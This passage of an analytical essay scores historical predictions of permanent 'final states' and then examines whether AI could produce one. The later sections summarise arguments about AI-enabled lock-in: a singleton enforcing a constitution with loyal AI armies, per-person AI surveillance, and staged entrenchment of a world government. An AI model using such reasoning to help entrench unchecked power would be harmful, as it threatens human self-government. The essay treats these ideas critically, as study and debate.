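| Dull infectious disease | Burnet and White, 1972 | Partly | Ended | No |
| Human workers go the way of horses | Leontief, 1983 | Not yet | – | Open |
| Liberal democracy for most people | Fukuyama, 1989 | Partly | Ended | Disputed |
| Fertility settled at replacement level | United Nations, 1996 | No | – | None given |
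| Windows dominant on personal computers | Judge Jackson, 1999 | Yes | Still standing | Yes |
| No more depressions in America | Lucas, 2003 | Yes | Still standing | Partly |
| A calm economy | Bernanke, 2004 | Yes | Ended | Partly |
| MySpace as a natural monopoly | Barrett, 2007 | Yes | Ended | Partly |

Eight of the 23 predicted states arrived in full and six in part. Six did not arrive, and three have not arrived but had no deadline. Of the 14 that arrived at least in part, seven have ended, six continue and one can't be scored for persistence.

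Only two of the eight states that fully arrived, those forecast by Jenner and Orwell, did not yet exist at the time of the forecast. The other six already existed, so their forecasters predicted only that they would last, and four of the six have ended. In all, seven states have ended, five of them within ten years of the forecast.

The mechanism worked fully in two cases and partly in eleven. Most of these forecasters understood something important about the process, but that was seldom enough to predict the final state correctly.

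These counts show a pattern, but they are not a base rate, because another author could pick a different 23 forecasts. The totals also depend on how the forecasts are divided. If Keynes's essay counted as two forecasts, the one about incomes would add a "yes" and the one about a 15-hour week would add a "no". Cases such as a social network and a nuclear standoff also have too little in common for an average across them to mean much.

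### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Estimating a base rate requires a sample chosen before the results are known. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked people who studied world politics how likely particular countries were to change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

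In both years Tetlock asked whether each country would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. In 1997 he also asked about border changes, including regions breaking away. Nuclear status changed within 25 years in 5 of 42 cases, or 12%. India was one of the five, and Pakistan and North Korea count twice each because they were on both lists. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases, or 23%.

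These rates depend heavily on which countries are on the list. Tetlock and colleagues chose countries that a well-informed person might worry about and left out places like Iceland. If the list had covered all 200 or so countries, the three that went nuclear would have been about 1.5% of it.

The scores below are Brier scores, for which lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to something that happens is off by 0.3, and the score is the square of that, 0.09.

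| Method, 25 years ahead | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Say 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say that nothing will change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Give every case the true average rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Someone who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could have done fairly well by predicting no change for every country. Specialists did much better, giving an average chance of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the rest, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage over non-specialists on questions about borders.

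*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentators, discusses why expertise helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. The political scientist Daniel Treisman had suggested that a country needs a fairly definite set of things to get a bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Another commentator, Etel Solingen, thought non-specialists might have assumed that any threatened country able to build a bomb would eventually want one. The forecasts mostly fit Solingen's explanation. Non-specialists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance of getting a bomb, compared with 6% from specialists, and Taiwan 7%, compared with 1%.

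The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries became nuclear powers. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period. Their results show that 25-year forecasts can be good, but not that most of them are.

In 1997, eight years after Fukuyama's article, Tetlock asked the 34 forecasters a question directly relevant to final states. He asked whether power politics was becoming irrelevant or would continue to dominate the world, and the average answer was close to the middle of the scale. Forecasters who thought power politics would continue tended to see *less* risk of nuclear war, with correlations between −0.37 and −0.47 for periods of 10 to 100 years.

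Tetlock and colleagues had not expected this result. Because the sample was only 34 people, the true correlation could be as weak as about −0.1, and it would be unwise to build a theory on the result. But it is a reminder that someone can expect the old rules of politics to disappear without expecting anything stable to replace them.

### From 25 years to for ever

If 12% of countries change their nuclear status in 25 years, the hazard rate is about 0.5% a year. For borders it is about 1%. The table extrapolates from these rates, assuming they stay constant.

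| Period | Chance that nuclear status is unchanged | Chance that borders are unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 88% | 78% |
| 100 years | 60% | 36% |
| 500 years | 8% | 0.6% |

So "no change for 25 years" is usually a good bet, even for countries that Tetlock picked because they might change. But a forecaster who has been right about that for a whole career still has very little evidence for "no change ever".

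If a state has a hazard rate of *h* a year, its chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. With a hazard rate of 1%, 10 out of 1,000 such states would end in the first year, and 1% of the remaining 990 would end in the second. About 366 would be left after a century, so each state has about a 37% chance of lasting that long.

People often make one of two mistakes when estimating how likely a state is to end within a given period. Some add up the yearly risks and conclude that a state with a 1% chance of ending each year is certain to end within a century. Others give almost the same probability for a century as for a decade.

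In the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average chance of 5% for the next ten years. If that risk stayed the same in every decade, it would add up to 40% over a century, which matches the average they gave for that period. Non-specialists gave 13% for the first ten years, which would add up to 75% over a century, but they gave 42%. The non-specialists may have expected the danger to fall, or they may not have thought about how it accumulates.

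A state is likely to last for a very long period only if its hazard rate is extremely low. To have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, it needs a hazard rate no higher than about 7 in 10 million a year. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, a state would have a 99.9% chance of surviving a century but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million years.

### What eighty quiet years can show

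Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a yearly risk such a record still allows. If something has not happened in *n* years, the highest yearly rate reasonably consistent with the record is about 3 divided by *n*. For eighty years, that is 3.75% a year. At that rate, the chance of seeing eighty years without an event would still be about one in twenty, which is the conventional statistical cutoff. The rule gives an upper limit rather than a best guess. The true rate could be far lower, but we can't tell whether it is from the record alone.

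It would take 300 years without a change to lower the upper limit on the yearly chance of a state ending to 1%. Lowering it to 7 in 10 million, the rate needed for an even chance of lasting a million years, would take more than four million years of observation. No historical record is that long, so a claim that a state will last a million years has to rest on an argument for why the state can no longer end, as there is for the absence of smallpox in nature.

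A long run without collapse can still raise the probability that a state is permanent. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a new regime can never end and a 90% chance that it has a 1% risk of ending each year. If the regime survives a century, the chance that it is permanent rises to 23%, which is higher but still less likely than not, because more than half of regimes with a 1% annual risk would have fallen by then.

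The same example shows the usual source of disagreement about very long periods. An ordinary regime has practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years, so this regime's chance is almost exactly 10%, whether its hazard rate would otherwise be 1% or 3%. The estimate depends almost entirely on how likely the rate is to be zero or close to it, and past regimes with ordinary hazard rates provide little evidence about that if the new one is different in kind.

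### Whether the long peace is a real change

The decades since 1945 have had fewer large wars between countries than the decades before. People have drawn conclusions from earlier periods like this. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes the Victorian historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who thought wars were clearly becoming less frequent. Part of his evidence was that Britain had "remained at peace for nearly forty years" before the Crimean War.

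In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Aaron Clauset tested whether the peace since 1945 is better evidence. He used the 95 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, and called the deadliest quarter "large", meaning more than about 26,600 deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the period above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
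| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset tested whether chance could explain the drop after 1939. He kept the dates on which the 95 wars began but gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes, creating an imaginary history in which the risk of a large war never changed. Across many such histories, 62% had a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the period after 1939, and about 11% had a stretch as violent as 1914–39.

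Chance can do this because wars vary so much in size. Half of them killed fewer than about 8,000 soldiers, while the Second World War killed more than 16 million. Clauset compares this with an America where heights vary in the same way but the average is the same as today. In that country, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking down a line of these people would pass many short ones in a row and might conclude that no giants were left.

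Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) estimates that this peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be distinguishable from chance. "Peace" here means only that large wars continue at the slower rate of one every 12.8 years. If there had been no large wars at all after 2003, the wait would have been just a few decades shorter, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has since ruled out that possibility.

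Clauset's test would miss a moderate fall in the risk of war, as he acknowledges, so his result does not show that nothing changed after 1945. The test also uses only the dates and sizes of wars. In the Nautilus interview *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he said that a model that included who fought, where and why might somewhat shorten the time the peace must last to count as a real change.

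Other statisticians have found signs of a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked at wars of all sizes, not just the deadliest. They concluded that the pattern of battle deaths had been less constant than earlier research suggested, and that 1950 was the most likely date of a change for the better. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) also finds a change at about 1950, along with others at about 1910, in the 1830s and in 1994. But a real change may not be final. If the pattern did shift in about 1910 and again in about 1950, the pattern that began with the first shift lasted about 40 years. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, still describe claims of a lasting trend towards fewer or smaller wars as controversial.

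### Whether old states are safer

A state might become permanent if its chance of ending in any given year fell as it grew older. For instance, an empire that has survived for 500 years has evidently coped with bad harvests, weak emperors and hostile neighbours, so it might be less likely to collapse than a new one.

Samuel Arbesman tested this idea in 2011 with 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifetimes closely fitted an exponential distribution, the pattern produced when the same share of surviving empires ends each year, whatever their age. The average lifetime was about 220 years, so that share was roughly 0.45%. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the test with 168 empires and found the same pattern, with an average of 298 years. Half of those empires ended within 210 years.

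If this is right, an empire that has lasted 500 years is as likely to fall next year as a new one. Ciliberti suggests this is because empires face rivals that keep adapting too.

The results depend partly on what counts as one empire. The data count Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty separately. Two of the 168 empires, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, lasted around 2,000 years. If an empire's risk of ending stayed constant over time, the chance of even one in the sample lasting that long would be only about 20%. A few states may be unusually durable, or historians may have overstated how long these two lasted.

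In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply over a state's first two centuries or so, then levelled off. They suggest that states may weaken as they damage their environment, grow more complex or become more unequal. The two findings disagree about young states, but neither shows the risk falling with age, as it would have to for a state to last for ever.

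A falling hazard rate may not be enough if it falls too slowly. The table compares three states that all start with a hazard rate of 1% a year.

| Yearly hazard rate | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | A million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 1% in the first century, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 37% | 5% | 0.006% |
| 1% in the first century, then 1/2%, 1/4%, 1/8% and so on | 37% | 13% | 13% |

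In the middle row, the hazard rate approaches zero, but the state is still certain to end eventually because the risks of all the later centuries add up without limit. In the bottom row, the risks add up to a finite total, so the state has a 13% chance of never ending. An observer could not tell these two states apart after two centuries, because their hazard rates would have been identical until then.

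### Getting in and getting out

A state that ends can return, as democracy has in many countries, so its long-run prospects depend on two rates. The entry rate is the chance per year that the state begins when it is absent, and the exit rate is the chance per year that it ends when it is present. If both are constant, the share of time a country spends in the state settles at the entry rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

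According to Przeworski and Limongi's figures for 1950–90, 0.7% of the poorest non-democracies became democracies each year, and 12.5% of the poorest democracies stopped being democracies. If those rates had continued, a country that poor would have been a democracy about 5% of the time in the long run (0.7 / (0.7 + 12.5) ≈ 0.05).

Rich countries were very different. With their entry rate of 3.3% and an exit rate of 0.4%, about the highest exit rate the record allows, a rich country would be a democracy about 89% of the time. Each democratic period would last 250 years on average, and after it collapsed, democracy would usually return within a few decades.

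The difference between an exit rate of 0.4% and zero rarely matters in practice. Someone choosing where to retire can treat a rich democracy as safe in either case. But democracy would be a final state, in the sense of never ending, only if the exit rate were zero or fell fast enough. At any constant rate above zero, a country that lasted long enough would repeatedly leave democracy and return to it.

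The two rates also explain why the state that is easiest to enter need not be the one that lasts. Suppose a country switches between monarchy and republic every few decades, and each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling under a regime that nobody can remove. It has a 63% chance of being under that regime within 1,000 years. But an observer during the first century or two would probably see only monarchies and republics, and might reasonably conclude that the country would always alternate between them.

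A regime's exit rate is hard to bring down to zero because it is the sum of the risks from each way the regime could end. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.5% from invasion, 0.3% from revolt and 0.2% from a disputed succession, or about 1% in total. If the regime eliminates the first two risks, the remaining 0.2% still gives it an even chance of falling within about 350 years. If it then cuts the succession risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, it has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years, which is longer than any government has lasted but still far from permanent.

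## Why the predictions failed, and when the record applies to AI

Most of the forecasters scored above understood the change they were writing about but were wrong about where it would end. Six mistakes account for much of this error.

When James Burnham predicted in 1941 that a super-state would form around Germany, he mistook the current winner for the final one. This mistake is tempting because the current winner's strengths are easy to see, while the eventual winner may still look weak or not exist yet.

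The United Nations correctly predicted that fertility would fall, but it was wrong that the decline would stop at 2.1 children per woman. While a trend continues, forecasters have plenty of evidence of its direction but very little of where it will stop. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) describe a similar case in *Making AI Inevitable*. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis modelled the growth of internet use with an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. He expected use to settle at around 72%, though he called the figure notional. Internet use in the United States has reached about 92% and is still rising.

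Bertrand Russell said the world had to choose between one government and ruin. Ruling out every outcome but one works as an argument only if the list of outcomes is complete, and his list omitted a long nuclear standoff.

Marx and Engels expected the workers who were losing out under capitalism to overthrow it, but most workers in the richest countries pressed for a better deal within it instead. People who lose from a trend have the strongest reason to interfere with it, so it may never run its full course.

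Ivan Bloch assumed that no later invention would help the attacker, and tanks and aircraft did so within about 20 years.

Ben Bernanke expected the calm economy of 2004 to last, treating a good outcome as a stable one. But a good outcome can need continued work to maintain.

### What the lasting predictions had in common

Six of the predicted states still hold. The reason is clearest for smallpox, which cannot return from nature because no animal carries the virus and survivors do not keep spreading it. Fear of retaliation deters a deliberate attack that would end the nuclear standoff, but an accident could still end it. Windows still dominates personal computers because users who switch give up the programs written for it. Both forecasts whose mechanism worked fully, Edward Jenner's and Judge Jackson's, are among the six.

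The other three states can last a long time, but they depend more on people staying willing and able to maintain them. The United States has avoided another depression partly because its government and central bank intervened on a huge scale in 2008 and 2020. Chronic disease remains the main cause of death only as long as medicine keeps infections down, and high incomes last only as long as people keep producing.

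### The end-of-history illusion

People may also underestimate change in their own lives. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) uses Fukuyama's phrase for a tendency to expect little personal change in the future despite having changed a lot in the past. The researchers ran six studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 and recruited most of them through a television show's website.

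In the largest study, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality questionnaire. The researchers asked a random part of the group to answer again as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest to answer as they expected to in ten years. They compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories, and so on for every age, so that both covered the same decade of life. People remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted. The same was true of values, and of preferences such as a favourite food or hobby.

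The illusion may also cost people money. In a study of 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others would pay only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years before.

This pattern could also arise if people exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The two sets of scores had a similarity of 0.52, where 1 means no change. The similarity was 0.51 for people's memories and 0.65 for their predictions, so people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.

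Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, replied that this comparison was unreliable because the two surveys used different questionnaires. He also pointed out that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If someone is equally likely to become shyer or more outgoing, "no change" is their best single guess, even if they are certain to change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly addressed this by asking 1,163 people only how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and still found the gap. Some expectations of stability are also realistic. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more open and extraverted but did not expect this to continue, which is roughly how these traits develop.

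A better test is to follow the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used a survey in which 2,390 Americans rated their lives from 0 to 10 three times, about nine years apart. The second time, they also predicted what their rating would be ten years later. Only 36% expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much.

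Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They measured the size of each person's change and ignored its direction, because if one person's rating rises by two points and another's falls by two, the average stays the same although both people have changed. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, confirmed that by this measure ratings moved by 0.97 points on average, against a predicted 0.82. But when they took direction into account, they found that people had expected too much improvement. Some of the 0.97 may be noise, since a person who answers on a bad day and then on a good day nine years later will seem to have changed.

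The evidence is stronger for personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. The respondents rated personality traits as changing less than nearly all the others. But in data on 166,971 people from eight long-running surveys, personality changed about as much as things like income and life satisfaction, and often more. The respondents were rating people in general, though, not predicting their own future.

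### From people to societies

These findings are weak evidence about forecasts for whole societies, because people don't seem to expect their country to stand still. In *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation*, Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang (2022) gave 912 Americans and Britons a minute at a time to list good or bad events in their own or their country's past or future. In spring 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 restrictions, people's lists implied that both their own lives and their countries were getting worse. After the restrictions ended, pessimism about their own lives eased, but pessimism about their countries remained. In *Beyond the perception of present economic inequality*, Scatolon, Galdi and colleagues (2026) reported two studies in which 600 Italians thought wealth inequality had grown and would go on growing. They seemed to be extending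 a trend, which is a different mistake from expecting it to stop.

The illusion may not even apply to everyone's view of themselves. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found that Americans and Japanese differ in how susceptible they are to it, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

Quoidbach and colleagues suspect that people find future change hard to imagine and conclude that it is unlikely. A forecaster who can't think of a successor to liberal democracy might likewise conclude that one is unlikely, though none of these studies tested forecasters.

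The illusion would matter more directly if people could fix their own values permanently. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks future technology may allow this, and that a religious zealot might choose to make their faith unshakeable. People who overestimate how settled their values are would be more willing to do so.

### Six questions for a new claim

The mistakes above suggest six questions to ask about any predicted final state. Suppose someone claims that English will always be the world's common language.

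1. **Which variable settles?** The claim could be about how many people learn English or how much of the world's science and trade uses it, and one of these could fall while another rises.
2. **What closes each exit route?** Latin and French each held a similar position in Europe and lost it, so the forecaster has to explain why English won't go the same way.
3. **Who would gain by leaving?** A small firm that switched to another language would mostly lose customers, but a country with a very large economy might gain if foreigners had to learn its language.
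4. **What could later technology do?** Good live translation could remove the need for a common language.
5. **Which other outcomes did the forecaster consider?** A choice between English and Chinese leaves out a world with several regional languages.
6. **What would count against the claim?** One answer would be a 20-year fall in the share of the world's pupils who study English.

These questions should fit the old cases, because they come from cases whose outcomes were already known. Good answers to them also don't guarantee a good forecast. For example, Bernanke reported evidence against his own explanation and still expected the calm to last.

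### Whether AI belongs with past technologies

Someone who expects AI to bring about a final state can accept that most earlier forecasts of this kind failed and still argue that AI is different. This is a dispute about the reference class, the set of past cases a new case should be compared to.

The case for applying the record to AI is that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy as electricity and the internet did. Firms take years to reorganise around such a technology, and meanwhile people compete, adapt and invent other things. Fisher and Severini report that many economists see AI this way, and that some expect bottlenecks to slow it. By a 2020 estimate, research productivity halves about every 13 years because new ideas are getting harder to find. But that estimate describes research by people, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI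 did the research.

MacAskill gives the case against using the record. He points out that a roulette ball moves wildly while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. If AI removed the usual ways regimes end, such as rebellion and the death of rulers, the fact that past regimes ended would be weak evidence about future ones. Similarly, smallpox outbreaks had returned for centuries, but that record was no guide to what would happen once the virus had nowhere left to survive.

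The roulette comparison shows that constant change can end, but not that it will. The ball stops because friction slows it and nobody pushes it again, but AI could add new causes of change. MacAskill expects it to produce an explosion of new technology, and he thinks upheavals from invention would stop only once society had discovered nearly everything it could. Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. His objection rules out a regime that lasts literally for ever, but one that lasted a billion years would be permanent for any practical purpose.

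In 2025, people on both sides of the argument published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, setting out what they agreed on. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had described AI as a normal technology, while Daniel Kokotajlo and others had written a scenario in which it transforms the world within a few years. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if such AI came into use within a decade, it would not be normal at all.

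They therefore disagreed mainly about how soon such AI would come. Kapoor and Narayanan thought building it would require a lot of real-world feedback, which would limit the pace. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the disagreement "paradigmatic", because Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to improve itself until arguments about what it can't do no longer matter.

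But this is mostly a disagreement about the transition. Even if AI improves itself very quickly, a forecaster still has to show which state will follow and why it will last. Most of the older forecasts failed at those steps. A slow transition can also end in a lasting state. The world was declared free of smallpox almost 180 years after Jenner's prediction.

### A dispute about how to read history

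Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge alone cannot settle whether AI will transform society. They identify three questions on which the two sides disagree: whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether innovation will speed up, continue at its current pace or stagnate.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks technological progress as a whole grows exponentially. Modis, from whom Kurzweil took much of his data, thinks it is in the middle of an S-curve. Exponential and S-curve growth look almost the same early on. The table compares a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year with one that starts out the same way but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000.

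| Years | Exponential growth | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Someone who had seen only the first five years could not tell whether there was a ceiling, let alone where it was. They could choose between the curves only by relying on a view of how technology usually develops.

Fisher and Severini put the heavier burden of proof on those who expect a transformation, who they say must show that technology will keep growing exponentially. That asks too much, because growth on an S-curve could also transform society if the ceiling were high enough. People who rely on the record make an assumption too, that the causes of past change will continue to operate. Evidence could settle part of the dispute. The joint statement in Asterisk said its writers were developing measures to show early which of their two futures was coming.

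### A century of expected catastrophes

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that since the First World War people have repeatedly expected some technology to destroy civilisation. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. European civilisation survived the bombing of the Second World War. People later feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation and pollution. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry would run out of raw materials. Landau-Taylor replies that food and metals are now far more abundant than they were then.

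In his account, thinkers first show that a catastrophe is possible and then jump to the claim that it is close. The public loses interest after 20 or 30 years. He thinks fears about AI follow this pattern, but he also says each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning, and that technology's destructive power has grown since 1918.

The repeated failures are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If one of these technologies had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to count the predictions, so survivors will always find that forecasts of extinction failed, however large the risk was. Some warnings also led people to act. Landau-Taylor notes that most wealthy countries required industry to control its pollution during the 1970s. It is still worth checking for the jump from "possible" to "soon", and forecasts of a final state often make a similar jump from "possible" to "permanent".

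The record can also apply to some causes of change but not others. If AI ended disputes over who should rule next, for example, past invasions could still be a good guide to the risk of invasion. Anyone who says AI makes the record irrelevant therefore has to show that AI would remove every major cause of change.

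## One lasting ruler or a lasting balance of powers after AI

The most detailed attempts to show that AI could remove the usual causes of change are about a singleton. Bostrom's definition requires some durability, since a world government that rebels could overthrow would not be a singleton. The main doubt is therefore whether anything that powerful will ever arise.

Bostrom thought the world would probably come under one lasting ruler, partly because political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nation states and international bodies, and extending that trend leads to a single unit. But the trend is weak evidence of where growth will stop, and by one measure it has reversed, since the United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193.

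Bostrom's other reasons for expecting a singleton are better. An agency far ahead in AI could use its lead to stop anyone else from catching up. A singleton could also prevent arms races, as supporters of world government argued in 1946, and a terrible war might persuade people to create one. It could form without conquest if every advanced society came to share the same values. Bostrom added that some technologies work against a singleton, such as strong encryption, which makes people harder to control from the centre.

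### Three steps to a lasting institution

Bostrom wrote only a few lines on why a singleton might last. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case. It argues that human-level AI would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. It does not claim that this is likely, and it grants that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals can never be changed.

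To enforce a constitution forever, the world's governments would first have to preserve its meaning. The text alone would not be enough. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, about a moral problem created by new technology. But governments could consult an AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the constitution's founders to learn what the founders would have thought.

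Computers can store such a system almost without error by keeping several copies and using the value that most copies have for each digit. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong by the next check, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of seven about once in 3 million. This works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a building destroys every copy inside, so the institution would have to spread them around the world.

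The second step is to have AI systems carry out the constitution faithfully. This depends on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say nobody has solved this problem, but that a lasting institution requires solving only an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive, because a ruler without rivals has no need to compete.

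Even a loyal system might change as it learns about the world. The institution could limit this by resetting its systems often, having several of them judge each case separately, and having less experienced systems check more experienced ones. For an important decision, it could load the original version and ask it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of asking the Supreme Court, to learn what the US Constitution means. A very cautious institution could also ban any research that might change its systems' values, including philosophy.

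The third step is to keep everyone else from stopping the institution. This step assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumber people, and assign one to watch each person if necessary. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year to watch one person continuously. If the price fell sixfold every decade, the slowest rate among the cited historical estimates, this would cost about $2,400 a year after 20 years.

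Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Toby Ord puts the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, since it could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sun.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have ruled out every way an AI system's values might drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing. Leaving aside the risk of meeting aliens, they think a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years.

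### How AI might close each exit route

To explain why past instability may not continue, they go through four ways in which governments have ended or changed.

Foreign powers can destroy a government, as Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. They can also weaken one by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, even without AI, because there would be no foreign countries. But somebody would first have to unite the world, and the argument only assumes that a large majority of the world's powers could do so if they wanted to.

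Old age and death bring new rulers with new ideas. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing too. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that ending ageing alone would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, evidently because most dictators lose power in other ways.

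New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in large settlements and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped to spread Protestantism. This source of change would end if society eventually discovered every important technology. It could end earlier if one group were so far ahead that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it. That group would have to control inventions or at least get them first.

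Revolts often succeed because soldiers or police refuse to defend the government. A government that replaced human soldiers with loyal AI systems would not have that problem, and an unarmed population could not defeat it from outside. Such a government would depend on its AI systems being aligned with it. Human soldiers rarely all change sides at once, but a flaw shared by every copy of the AI system could make the whole army fail together.

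Three of the four routes therefore close only if a ruler already dominates the world, and the fourth, ageing, matters little by itself. The argument is much stronger on how a singleton could last than on how one would come about.

### Reaching permanence in stages

MacAskill expects AI to speed up its own development, so that even a small lead could soon become decisive, and he thinks one country or alliance will probably become far more powerful than the rest. Its leaders would have reasons to secure their position quickly, such as fear of new biological weapons and the prospect of living indefinitely. They might also be able to design the next generation to approve of them, and if that ruled out rebellion, they would not need to watch their subjects.

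A government could become permanent without planning for it at the start. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government can at first secure their power for only 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

How long the government lasts depends heavily on the risk in each stage. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it will eventually fall, but it has about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which takes 10,230 years, and about a 17% chance of lasting a million years. If its chance of failure instead halves with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

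MacAskill has no data on how quickly such a government would become safer. He relies on how often rulers have tried to entrench themselves, from medieval crusades against heresy to Stalin's purges. These cases are good evidence that some people will try, but most of the regimes he mentions have since ended.

### Three objections

The economist Robin Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias to a similar argument in MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Hanson objected that living forever does not give anyone stable values or power over others. Cities, firms and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a lot. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep rewriting it, and old programs stop working as the systems around them change. Many immortal beings could also keep competing with each other.

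Hanson thinks the only nearly workable route to a permanent ruler is for one AI system to quickly become more capable than all of humanity, and he doubts this will happen. MacAskill favours holding back competition while humanity reflects on its values, but Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to do this could itself become permanent.

Resetting AI systems and consulting the originals partly answers the comparison with firms, which can't reload their founders, but it doesn't answer his doubt about the takeover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a dominant institution, so their argument doesn't depend on how quickly AI improves, but they also give no reason to expect one.

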